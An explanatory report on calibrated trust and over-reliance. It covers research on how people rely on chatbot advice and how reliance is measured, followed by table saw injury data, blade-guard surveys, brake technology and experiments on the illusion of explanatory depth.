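# Whether people's everyday trust in tools, from power drills to chatbots, is calibrated, and how design affects over-reliance

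## What it means for trust in a tool to be calibrated

People use many tools that they could not explain, and they have to judge how far to trust them. Someone might drill into a kitchen wall to put up a shelf, or ask a chatbot whether they can take a painkiller with their blood pressure tablets, without knowing how the drill works or how the chatbot arrived at its answer. (A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation using a large language model, a system trained on text.) Going ahead anyway is usually sensible, because nobody has time to study every device in the house.

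The man and the woman differ in how soon they can find out that the tool has gone wrong. If the man uses the wrong bit for the wall, the drill squeals, smokes or stalls, and he knows within seconds. A wrong answer about tablets reads much like a right one, so the woman may learn of the mistake days later, from a pharmacist or from feeling ill, or she may never connect her illness with the answer. Researchers call such information outcome feedback, meaning that it comes from outside the tool and shows whether the output was right. The drill doesn't always give a warning either, for example when there is a cable behind the plaster. But how soon users can discover a tool's mistakes is relevant to nearly everything known about whether people trust their tools too much or too little.

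### Trust and its grounds

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A person doesn't need to trust a tool if its result is certain or its failure would do no harm.

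Lee and See describe three grounds for trust. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether that suits the job. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the present use is one they intended. The man with the drill has some of each: he remembers the holes it made last year, he can watch the bit cut, and he bought a model meant for masonry. The woman has less to go on than she may think. Her impression of the chatbot's performance comes from earlier answers, few of which she checked. She cannot see how it works, and because it will discuss anything, it is hard to tell which uses its designers intended.

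Trust can then fit or fail to fit what the tool can do. Lee and See describe the fit in three ways:

- **Calibration** is the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds the capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent tool and a mediocre one almost equally.
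- **Specificity** is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Someone might trust a chatbot with capital cities but not with doses, or trust a drill less as its battery runs down.

From here on, this report uses "calibration" in a slightly narrower sense, to mean the match between how reliable a user thinks a tool is and how reliable it is. Trust as an attitude is hard to compare with reliability because it has no unit like right answers per hundred. Nobody can say, for example, whether a 5 on a seven-point trust scale is too high for a tool that errs one time in five. The report also uses "discrimination" to mean the user's ability to tell the cases where the tool is right from those where it is wrong. This applies Lee and See's concepts of resolution and specificity to individual cases.

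### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a user feels about a tool, while reliance is what the user does with it, such as following its output or leaving that output unchecked. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

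Everyday speech blurs trust and reliance. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of drivers who say they trust their navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stay on their usual road. In their account, a person weighs how trustworthy the tool seems against how risky it seems to do without it. So someone can judge the tool correctly and still decide badly. A driver who knows exactly how good the navigation system is, but underestimates her own knowledge of the roads, will follow it when she should not.

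People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions described in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted AI less than human experts because it made up facts and was weak at mathematics. But they relied on AI more, because social barriers made it harder to turn to the experts. A survey that asked those students only about trust would have wrongly suggested that they relied more on the experts.

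Researchers still describe poor reliance on automation with terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. It does not have its everyday meaning of using a tool for the wrong job, such as hammering with a drill. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, because people stop heeding a device that raises them. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, and it applies to designers and managers. Later work mostly uses "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" instead of "misuse" and "disuse". Two more specific terms come from laboratory work on automation. Automation bias is using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information, and complacency is checking less often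 than the failure rate and the stakes warrant.

### A calibrated user who misses 18 errors out of 20

Suppose a user expects a tool to be right 80% of the time. She asks it 100 questions and it gets 80 right, so her belief is perfectly calibrated. But when she decides which answers to accept, she accepts 77 of the 80 right ones and 18 of the 20 wrong ones.

She kept 96% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so whether an answer was right made little difference to whether she kept it. Of the 95 answers she kept, 77 were right, or 81%. If she had discarded five answers at random, she would have kept 76 right ones on average, only one fewer than she kept by reviewing them.

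A second user might have the same tool and the same belief about its reliability, but accept 78 of the right answers and only 2 of the wrong ones, compared with the first user's 18. Both would say in a survey that the tool is 80% reliable, and both might well get the same score on a trust questionnaire. A single trust score measures a person's view of the tool as a whole, so it misses differences in how people handle individual answers.

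The two abilities require different information. A user can learn from a news report or the label on the box how reliable a tool is on average. To tell a right answer from a wrong one, the user needs a clue that comes with the answer, such as an odd figure or a source that does not match. With a drill, the clue might be a hole that starts to go off course.

The same distinction applies to language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) contrasts knowing the average error rate with knowing which answers are wrong, and collects measurements of how well a model's own confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, most models score between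 0.70 and 0.85. The first user's accept-or-reject decisions would score 0.53. Even the models' scores are too low to filter out most errors without losing many right answers. In one example from the paper, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% would require withholding more than half of its valid answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both calibration and discrimination in people. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Such estimates can be compared directly with how often the answers were right. The researchers also compared them with the model's internal confidence, which participants never saw, and called the shortfalls in people's estimates a calibration gap and a discrimination gap. When people read the models'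 ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the method will stay useful longer than the specific figures.

How much does poor discrimination cost, compared with simply following a tool too often? Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a way to separate the two. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Then they compute four scores:

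- *R*, the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks the better of the two recommendations on each case, given the information available.
- *Rm*, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but may choose the best cases for it.
- *B*, the score the participants achieved.
- *R0*, the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.

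Reliance loss is the loss from following the tool too often or too rarely, calculated as (*R* − *Rm*) / (*R* − *R0*). Discrimination loss is the loss from following it in the wrong cases, calculated as (*Rm* − *B*) / (*R* − *R0*).

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The main version of the calculation overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do, because it treats the outcomes in the data as knowable in advance, though Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version led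 to the same conclusions.

Telling people how accurate an AI is may affect more than calibration. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss but a similar reliance loss compared with people who saw heatmap explanations. Perhaps knowing that the AI was much better than they were helped them see when to drop their own view.

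### How researchers measure over-reliance

Most experiments use a judge-advisor method. The participant answers a question, sees the tool's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them worked in this way. The first answer shows what the advice changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four cases in which the user and the tool start on opposite sides of the truth:

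| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

The table leaves out cases where the user and the tool both start out wrong. These cases matter for a tool that tends to agree with its user, because it can do harm by confirming an error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AI systems available. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams passed up correct help rose to 64.5%.

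The older approach doesn't require users to answer before seeing the advice. It measures the share of wrong advice that a user followed, which is 90% for the first user above. This measure includes confirmed errors, but it can't distinguish a person whom the tool misled from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

An over-reliance rate also depends on which cases it is a percentage of. The first user's 18 errors, for example, are 90% of the wrong answers but 18% of all the answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports over-reliance of 1.7% and under-reliance of 3.9%. These figures suggest near-perfect use partly because the 1.7% is a share of all the cases in which the humans were initially right, including those in which the AI was also right and so could not mislead them. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

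Cruder measures are also common. Agreement is how often the final answer matches the advice, and the switch fraction is how often people change their answer after seeing it. Weight of advice is how far people move a numerical estimate toward the advice: someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. All three measure how much the advice influences people, so they can't distinguish someone who learns from a good tool from someone who gives in to a bad one. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies reported, measures correctness, but it can be high just because the tool is good and the person accepts everything.

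The two-step method also differs from ordinary life, where people go to the tool first. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice might change how they treat it. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in a task on predicting re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy, though Guo and colleagues' reanalysis gives some reason to doubt that the conditions were equivalent. Of the 22 studies, 20 used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise. Crowd workers judging a stranger's case have less reason to check the advice than people about to take a pill, because a mistake wouldn't harm them.

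Questionnaires cost less than observing behaviour but are a less direct guide to it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reproduces a widely used set of 12 statements that people rate from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive" and "The system has integrity". None of the statements is about how often the system is right. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on both the 12-item scale and a three-item version change when experimenters vary how trustworthy a system is, and scores on the short version predict people's intention to rely on the system. Scores are less closely linked to what people then do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following AI advice at *r* = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

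All of these methods are harder to apply to chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) identifies three difficulties. The first is that people use chatbots interactively, so there is often no single moment when they accept or reject advice, and the influence builds up over many turns. The second is that the output is complex text, which may be partly right, and a user may act on only part of it. The woman with the tablets might ask about the painkiller, then about an alternative, then about timing, and act only on the timing, which makes it unclear whether she followed the advice. The third is that people use chatbots for almost any purpose, including advice on careers or relationships, where there is no answer key.

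Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output people adopt, whether they click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and whether they achieve their goal. By the last measure, a user who relies on the chatbot and misses her goal has over-relied. This helps where no answer key exists, but the verdict depends partly on luck. Someone who sensibly follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 counts as over-relying the one time it is wrong, while someone who relies on a tool recklessly and gets a good result does not. They also argue, reasonably, that evidence of widespread over-reliance on chatbots is thin partly because good measures are missing, but the lack of measures doesn't show that the problem is large.

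### When it makes sense not to check

If the first user gets only half the questions right on her own and cannot tell the tool's errors from its successes, her best policy is to accept every answer it gives. Out of 100 questions, she would get 80 right instead of 50, but an experimenter would record that she followed 100% of the wrong advice. A standard that people should accept the tool's advice only when it is right requires them to already know what they are using the tool to find out.

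Checking the answer changes this. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats verification as a separate action from using the AI or solving the problem alone, and one that takes effort. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the effort of checking, measured in the same units as *L*. If we ignore right answers that a check might wrongly reject, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

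If *p* is 0.2, a perfect check is worth making when an error would cause more than five times as much trouble as the check. The first user catches only one error in ten by rereading answers, so for her an error would have to cause more than fifty times as much trouble, and for most purposes she may as well not bother. If a call to a pharmacist takes ten minutes and catches nine errors in ten, it is worth making when a mistake would cause more than about an hour of trouble, and a bad drug interaction causes far more than that.

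People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. With easy mazes, showing an explanation made no difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. With hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less work than solving the maze, it reduced over-reliance. Paying people more for a correct answer also reduced it. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable flaw of the mind. That is convincing for mazes, where a participant can trace the path to the exit and knows what an error will cost her. But someone who asks a medical question may know neither *p* nor *L*. The average accuracy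 of 80% might conceal 99% on common questions and 60% on drug interactions, so a decision not to check that is sensible given the average could be a mistake for a question about drug interactions. The term "over-reliance" is best kept for such cases, where the user would have done better to check or reject the answer.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Injury records show where tools hurt people, but seldom how many uses went well or what the user believed. Owner surveys capture beliefs and reported habits. Experiments that ask people to explain everyday devices test whether people understand them as well as they think. Measuring directly how well people distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones requires studies in which the researchers know which outputs were wrong, as they usually do in laboratory work on automation and chatbots. Accident investigations can reconstruct what an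 operator saw and when, but they start from failures. Chatbot logs record real use at scale, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next and largely miss their private beliefs and later decisions. Trials of designs can show whether a change to the tool makes people catch more of its errors or merely follow it less.

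## What injury records and owner surveys show about power tools

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes a board into the blade. A drill with the wrong bit squeals or smokes before it does much harm. But a table saw sounds the same whether the user's hand is thirty centimetres from the blade or three, so the first sign of a mistake may be an injury.

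People expect a saw to cut, so trusting it mostly means feeling confident that using it won't injure them. Over-reliance then means skipping a precaution the user would have been better off taking. Table saws are a useful case because US officials have counted the injuries, estimated how many saws people own and asked owners how they use them.

### The risk of owning a table saw

*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a rule proposed by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that table saw blades caused 49,176 injuries needing medical treatment in 2017, when Americans had about 8.2 million table saws. Hospital emergency departments treated about 26,500 of these injuries, according to an estimate from a sample of hospitals, and CPSC used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

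Dividing the injuries by the saws gives a risk of 0.6% per saw per year, or about one in 167. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one injury over 20 years of ownership is 1 − (1 − 0.006)^20, or about 11%. Most of these injuries are cuts, but about 9% are amputations. The chance of an amputation is therefore about one in 1,800 per saw per year, and a little over 1% over 20 years.

These averages combine very different rates for different kinds of saw. Contractor saws, the medium-weight kind common in home workshops, had 951 injuries a year per 100,000 saws, compared with 559 for portable bench saws and 306 for heavy cabinet saws. At those rates, the chance of an injury over 20 years is about 17% for a contractor saw and 6% for a cabinet saw. The differences may come from who uses each kind, and how much, as well as from the saws themselves. The figures are also per saw, not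 per person, and several people may share a saw. Some woodworkers who commented on the proposed rule wanted CPSC to calculate the risk per cut instead, since people make millions of cuts a year without incident. That would be a better measure, but CPSC had no data on how many cuts people make.

An owner can learn very little about how risky his habits are from years without an injury. A man whose habits double the average risk, to 1.2% a year, still has a 79% chance of getting through 20 years without an injury, compared with 89% for the average owner. At 500 cuts a year, an average owner makes about 83,000 cuts for each injury. Every cut that ends well can seem to confirm that his habits are safe, and people tend to see less danger in what they know well.

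### Whether owners behave as if they knew the risk

In 2015 the research company EurekaFacts telephoned 200 table saw owners for CPSC's *Table Saw Blade Guard Survey* (2016). All of them owned saws that came with a modular blade guard, a removable cover made of separate parts that sits over the blade and lifts as the wood goes through. EurekaFacts recruited them through woodworking websites, email lists, classified advertisements and shops, and paid them $50 each. Because this was a convenience sample, the percentages may not hold for American owners in general.

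Of the saw owners, 77% called working with a saw moderately or very dangerous, and 83% thought the guard prevented hazards to a moderate or large extent. But only 42% said they never or rarely worked with the guard removed or out of the way. Another 28% sometimes did, and 31% often or always did.

The survey also makes it possible to compare what owners believed with what they did:

| Owner's view | Number of owners | Often or always worked without the guard |
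|---|---|---|
| Saw is not at all dangerous | 8 | 25% |
| Saw is slightly dangerous | 38 | 24% |
| Saw is moderately dangerous | 85 | 29% |
| Saw is very dangerous | 68 | 37% |
| Guard does not prevent hazards | 6 | 67% |
| Guard prevents them to a small extent | 24 | 63% |
| Guard prevents them to a moderate extent | 86 | 29% |
| Guard prevents them to a large extent | 80 | 18% |

In EurekaFacts's figures, owners who considered the saw more dangerous removed the guard more often, although its report said the opposite. The difference could easily be due to chance, or people who often work beside a bare blade may be more aware of the danger. Either way, the figures don't suggest that fear of the saw makes people use the guard. Owners who believed in the guard were more likely to use it, and that relationship was statistically significant, although some owners may have played down the guard's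 value to justify leaving it off.

CPSC staff summarised the survey as finding that more experienced users removed the guard more often, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among people with at least 21 years of experience, 40% often or always worked without the guard, compared with 26% of those with ten years or less, though the overall relationship between years of experience and removal was not statistically significant. The clear difference was in cuts that go only partway through the wood, for which 73% of the most experienced group had removed the guard, compared with 49% of the least experienced. Experienced woodworkers may make more of the cuts that require removing the guard.

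Whether the guard comes already fitted also seems to matter. Of owners whose saw came with the guard fitted, 16% often or always worked without it, compared with 36% of those who had to fit it themselves. EurekaFacts suggested that people see a part that comes loose in the box as optional. This is plausible, but EurekaFacts didn't assign saws to owners at random, and the two groups may have bought different kinds of saw for different kinds of work.

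Whether this behaviour fits the risk depends on how much time and effort the guard takes to use. As with checking a tool's answer, a precaution is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes. CPSC values the average blade injury at about $80,650, counting medical bills, lost work, and pain and suffering. At 0.6% a year, that is an expected annual loss of about $480 per saw. Assuming that a guard prevents half of the injuries and the owner makes 500 cuts a year, the guard is worth about 48 cents per cut, or one minute of the time of someone who earns $29 an hour. By this estimate, it makes sense to leave the guard on for any cut that it slows only a little. Spending several minutes to refit it for a single cut seems less worthwhile, which may be why a guard removed for one job stays off for many later ones.

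### Why owners take the guard off

Some of the reasons for removing the guard are sound. By far the most common, given by 82% of the owners, was that some cuts are difficult or impossible with the guard in place. For example, the guard gets in the way of cutting a dado, a groove across a board that holds the end of a shelf, because the blade stays buried in the wood. Owners also mentioned cutting very narrow strips, which leave no room for the guard beside the fence, and using sleds, which are sliding carriers that hold the wood. Someone who removes the guard to use a sled or a gripping tool may be replacing one precaution with another.

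Removing a guard to see better is harder to judge, because seeing the cut and controlling the board affect safety as well as convenience. In the CPSC survey, 44% had removed the guard because it blocked their view of the wood, and 36% because it made the wood harder to control. Another reason, given by 22%, was that it slowed them down, and professionals and semi-professionals gave this reason more than twice as often as hobbyists. The survey also found that 43% (86 people) had at some point removed the guard for a through cut, the ordinary kind that divides a board in two. Six of those 86 said they simply didn't like using it.

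A good reason for removing the guard once doesn't justify leaving it off afterwards. Of the owners who removed it, 32% put it back for the next cut that allowed it and 28% after finishing the job, but 16% never did. Another 12% put it back at "some other time", and nearly half of them said this meant when they remembered.

Knowing that a tool is wrong for a job doesn't always stop people from using it. Sabongi, Erazo and colleagues (2019), in *Circular saw misuse is related to upper limb injuries*, interviewed 104 patients with power saw injuries at a São Paulo hand surgery unit. Masonry saws, which are hand-held saws for brick and stone, had injured 58 of them, and 50 of those 58 had been cutting wood with a wood blade that fit the saw. Yet 34 of the 58 knew that the saw was unsuitable for wood. Masonry saws are cheap, light and easy to find, so someone who owns one may prefer to take the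 risk rather than buy another saw. Sabongi and colleagues doubted that more instruction would help much and suggested changing the fitting so that wood blades won't attach.

### What injured users can and cannot reveal

*Survey of Injuries Involving Stationary Saws* (Chowdhury and Paul, 2011) gives the most detailed picture of how table saw accidents happen. Chowdhury and Paul followed up people treated in US emergency departments in 2007 and 2008, reaching just under half of the cases they tried to follow. In 65.7% of the injuries to people operating table saws, the saw had no guard attached. Someone had removed the guard in three quarters of those cases, and in another fifth the saw had never had one.

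Whether removing the guard causes most injuries depends on how much sawing people do without one. Among the injured, about twice as many used a saw without a guard as with one. If people make half of their cuts without a guard, an unguarded cut is about twice as risky as a guarded one. If they make two thirds of their cuts without one, the risks are about equal and the injury figures are no evidence that guards help. Nobody in either survey counted cuts. EurekaFacts later asked owners how often they worked without the guard, but the question covered a newer design and left each owner to decide what "often" meant.

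More than half of injured users (52.6%) didn't know whether a guard could have prevented their injury, while 33.9% said it couldn't have and 13.5% said it could. An injury is immediate, strong feedback that something went wrong, but it doesn't show the user how the same cut would have gone with the guard on.

The injured operators' accounts include few warnings they could have heeded. One man, tired after about five hours of sawing, put his thumb into the blade while reaching for a finished piece. Another turned to push away a cat that had jumped from a shelf. A third, who nearly cut off the end of his little finger while trimming a picture frame, thought his hand was at least eight inches from the blade. He had done such work for years and said that "it has never happened to me before". Most people with his experience could say the same the day before an accident. About 64% of the injured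 operators had the saw's manual, but only 22% of those remembered any safety warning in it.

Experienced people make up a large share of the injured in Germany as well. In *Mind your hand during the energy crunch*, Frank, Hecht and colleagues (2010) re-examined 114 patients whom their hospital had admitted with hand injuries from circular saws, on average more than four years after the accident. When they were hurt, 86 of them had used such saws for over ten years, and only one was using a saw for the first time. The researchers concluded that experience does not seem to protect people.

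The conclusion doesn't follow, because the study includes only injured people. Three quarters of the patients had over ten years' experience, but so did about 63% of the American owners in the 2015 survey, most of whom presumably hadn't lost a finger. If experienced people also saw more often or for longer, they could be safer per cut and still make up most of the patients. The two samples come from different countries and involve different kinds of saw, so comparing them can't show that experience protects people either. A proper test would record how many hours injured and uninjured users spend sawing, then compare injuries per hour across levels of experience.

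After their injuries, 88 of the 114 patients went on using power tools. Most of the injuries were severe. In 67 patients, the accident caused a complete or partial amputation or tore tissue away, and patients took nearly 15 weeks on average to return to work or normal life. Many may have needed the tools, since more than 80% were manual workers and people in the area traditionally cut their own firewood. Someone who needs a saw may sensibly respond to an accident by working differently rather than giving up the saw, so carrying on is not necessarily a failure to learn. Frank and colleagues report how many patients continued, but not whether they became more careful. Only 13 patients said they had removed a safety device before the accident, a much smaller share than in the American survey. The saws may have differed, or patients may not have wanted to admit to their surgeons that they had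 removed one.

### A guard that comes off and a brake that stays on

A guard works only while the user leaves it in place. On older American table saws, the guard was built as one unit with the parts that prevent kickback, so users who took it off lost both protections. In kickback, the blade throws the wood back at the user and can drag a hand with it. The modular guard, introduced in 2007, lets the user remove the cover but keep the riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that stops the wood from closing on it. The industry's voluntary safety standard has required this design since January 2010.

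People seem to prefer the newer modular guard to the traditional one. Of the 143 owners in the 2015 survey who had used both, 52% used the modular guard more often and 17% used it less often. It is less clear whether it has reduced injuries. CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* reports a special study of accidents in 2017 in which the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws made with the traditional guard than on saws made with the modular one. But hospital figures showed no decline in injuries as the new saws replaced the old, and CPSC staff said they could not explain the conflict.

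In 2010, emergency departments treated about 34.7 blade injuries for every 10,000 table saws. By 2021, most saws had modular guards. Even if only half of all saws had them, a sevenfold drop in risk for those saws should have cut the overall rate by roughly 43%, to about 20. The estimate for 2021 was 29.9, with a margin of error from 24.0 to 35.7, and the estimate for 2020 was 39.1. These figures are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit, but they do not fit a sevenfold one unless people also began to saw much more.

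One explanation is that cautious people bought the new saws. Another is that the special study got the number of saws of each kind wrong, or misclassified some of the saws in its accidents, since the type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of those accidents. A third is that many people take the new guards off. The Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' group, analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015 and found that 35% involved saws with modular guards. More than half of those users had removed the guard before the injury. Guard removal would explain a disappointing result but not the sevenfold difference, so it is safest to treat the guard's benefit in ordinary use as unknown.

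With a brake, the user doesn't have to fit anything before a cut. SawStop began selling saws with brakes in 2004. Its saws put a small electrical signal on the blade. Touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a brake that stops the blade and drops it below the table within milliseconds. In CPSC's tests, a mechanical arm pushed a conductive rubber probe into the spinning blade at one metre per second. The SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into the probe, and a rival saw from Bosch, which worked differently, cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres. CPSC proposed a limit of 3.5 millimetres because deeper cuts are likely to need complex treatment.

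In real workshops, the brake had operated more than 7,000 times without a severe injury, according to data that SawStop gave to CPSC. SawStop had an obvious interest in the result, and the figure counts only the times the brake worked. CPSC assumed that brakes would remove 90% of the cost of blade injuries. The remaining 10% covers hands that move too fast for the brake, blades that cut someone while the motor is off, and users who have switched the brake off. Users sometimes need to switch it off because wet wood and aluminium conduct electricity and can trigger it by mistake. The saw turns the brake back on each time it restarts, so a forgetful user is left with the brake on, whereas forgetting to refit a guard leaves the guard off.

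The brake also changes what a user can learn from a mistake. Someone who touches the blade of an ordinary saw may lose a finger. If the saw has a brake, he gets a small cut, has to replace the cartridge, and learns immediately that something about the way he works is dangerous. He would rarely learn this so clearly from a guard.

### Whether a safer saw makes people careless

Several people who commented on the proposed rule argued that brakes would give users a false sense of security. This is an example of risk compensation, the theory that people accept a certain amount of danger, so when a device makes an activity safer they take less care and lose some or all of the benefit. Someone who trusts the brake might work faster, leave off the guard or stand where a piece of wood can hit them.

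CPSC replied that people strongly fear rare but horrible events such as amputations, and that nobody wants to touch a spinning blade even if the wound would be small. This is reasonable but not a measurement, and CPSC admitted it couldn't predict whether people would take less care. In its estimate of how well brakes would work, it listed complacency among the reasons some injuries would continue.

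The evidence so far doesn't settle whether risk compensation occurs. Injury totals stayed flat after modular guards arrived, which could reflect risk compensation but could also mean that many guards weren't being used. The 7,000 brake activations show what happens after a hand touches the blade, but not whether users touch it more often than they used to. The 2015 survey might have helped, since 12% of its owners had SawStop saws, but EurekaFacts didn't test whether guard removal varied by make of saw. The evidence lacks a comparison of how often users touch the blade, per hour of sawing, on saws with and without brakes.

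If a brake removes 90% of the harm from each contact with the blade, users would have to become careless enough to touch it ten times as often to cancel the benefit. If the brake removes only 70%, they would have to touch the blade more than three times as often. Many people seem unlikely to become that careless about a blade that still cuts them.

The calculation leaves out harm that the brake can't prevent. The brake doesn't stop wood from flying back at the user, and habits learned on a saw with a brake could be dangerous on a borrowed saw without one. Borrowing is common enough for this to matter, since 8.4% of the injured operators in Chowdhury and Paul's survey had borrowed the saw. In Lee and See's terms, the danger is poor specificity, where people extend trust that is justified for one saw to table saws in general. This risk is a better reason to worry about brakes than the idea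 that they would cancel out their own benefit.

CPSC's proposal would have required every new table saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres in the probe test. The agency expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and bench saws to go up by as much as $285 to $700. It estimated that the change would avoid about $3,150 in injury costs over the life of a bench saw. Much of that figure is a value for pain that CPSC took from jury awards. Medical costs and lost work make up about 31% of injury costs overall, which would be nearly $1,000 per bench saw. A buyer who turns down a brake may rarely use a saw, lack the money, or expect insurance to pay the bills. If none of these is true, her choice suggests she thinks her own risk is far below average.

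Most of the 437 comments on an earlier version of the rule opposed it. Many woodworkers, including some who already owned SawStop saws, said that people should decide for themselves which risks to accept. Others feared that the rule would give the patent holder a monopoly, or that higher prices would keep old saws in use. CPSC withdrew the proposal as of 29 September 2025. In its Federal Register notice, it stated only that it no longer intends to issue a final rule, and gave no new finding about whether brakes work. Americans can still buy a saw with a brake, but in 2023 the cheapest SawStop cost $900, while ordinary bench saws started below $150.

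## Experiments on how well people understand familiar devices

People tend to think they understand devices better than they do, which shows when they try to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people can use zippers, toilets and door locks but can't explain how they work. Similarly, someone can own a table saw for years, and know what the blade would do to a finger, without being able to explain why a board sometimes flies back.

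People under this illusion overestimate how well they understand a tool, but they may still be right about what it will do. Someone who is wrong about how well he understands his drill can be right that it will make a hole. The experiments therefore help separate what users need to know from what they can do without, but they don't measure whether people trust tools too much.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

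Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, described the illusion in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
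3. For four of the items, they wrote out how the thing works, step by step, showing how each step leads to the next.
4. They answered a question about each item that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

The question in step 4 is hard to bluff. In a later version of the experiment, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, asked students how pulling the handle of a hand pump makes air enter the chamber. Someone could pump up hundreds of tyres without ever wondering about this. (Pulling the handle enlarges the space inside, so the pressure there drops and air flows in from outside.)

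People rated their understanding of devices lower after explaining how they work than before. Across two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, the drop was 0.49 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium-sized. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating before explaining is higher than about 69% of the ratings afterwards.

Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked 50 people to rate their understanding of devices and 49 to rate their understanding of mental disorders, before and after trying to explain them. The average rating for the two groups together fell from 3.59 to 3.03, and the fall was larger for devices. These participants overestimated their understanding, but they hardly claimed to be experts, since even the device ratings averaged 3.65 across the two times, below the scale's midpoint of 4.

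Thinking about a topic and rating it twice doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drop. In another experiment, Zeveney and Marsh asked 50 people to explain eight mental disorders and another 50 to list as many characteristics of each as they could. Ratings fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained the disorders, but stayed at about 3 among those who listed characteristics. Someone may list the parts of a toilet and feel well informed until they have to explain how each part affects the next.

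### Why mechanisms catch people out

Rozenblit and Keil found no such drop for procedures like cooking pasta, and a much smaller one for facts and film plots. Someone who cooks pasta every week has rehearsed the steps many times. A person who tries to name the capital of Portugal knows within a second or two whether she can.

People get fewer chances to find out what they don't know about mechanisms. *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024) lists three reasons that Rozenblit and Keil gave for this. First, people mistake what they can work out with an object in front of them for what they already know. Someone holding a zipper can watch the slider push the teeth together, but may not remember how the teeth lock without it. Second, a mechanism can be explained at many levels, with no obvious place to stop. Someone who can correctly say that a toilet's handle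 lets the water out of the tank may feel finished before asking why the bowl empties. Third, people rarely explain devices to anyone, so they get almost no feedback on whether they could.

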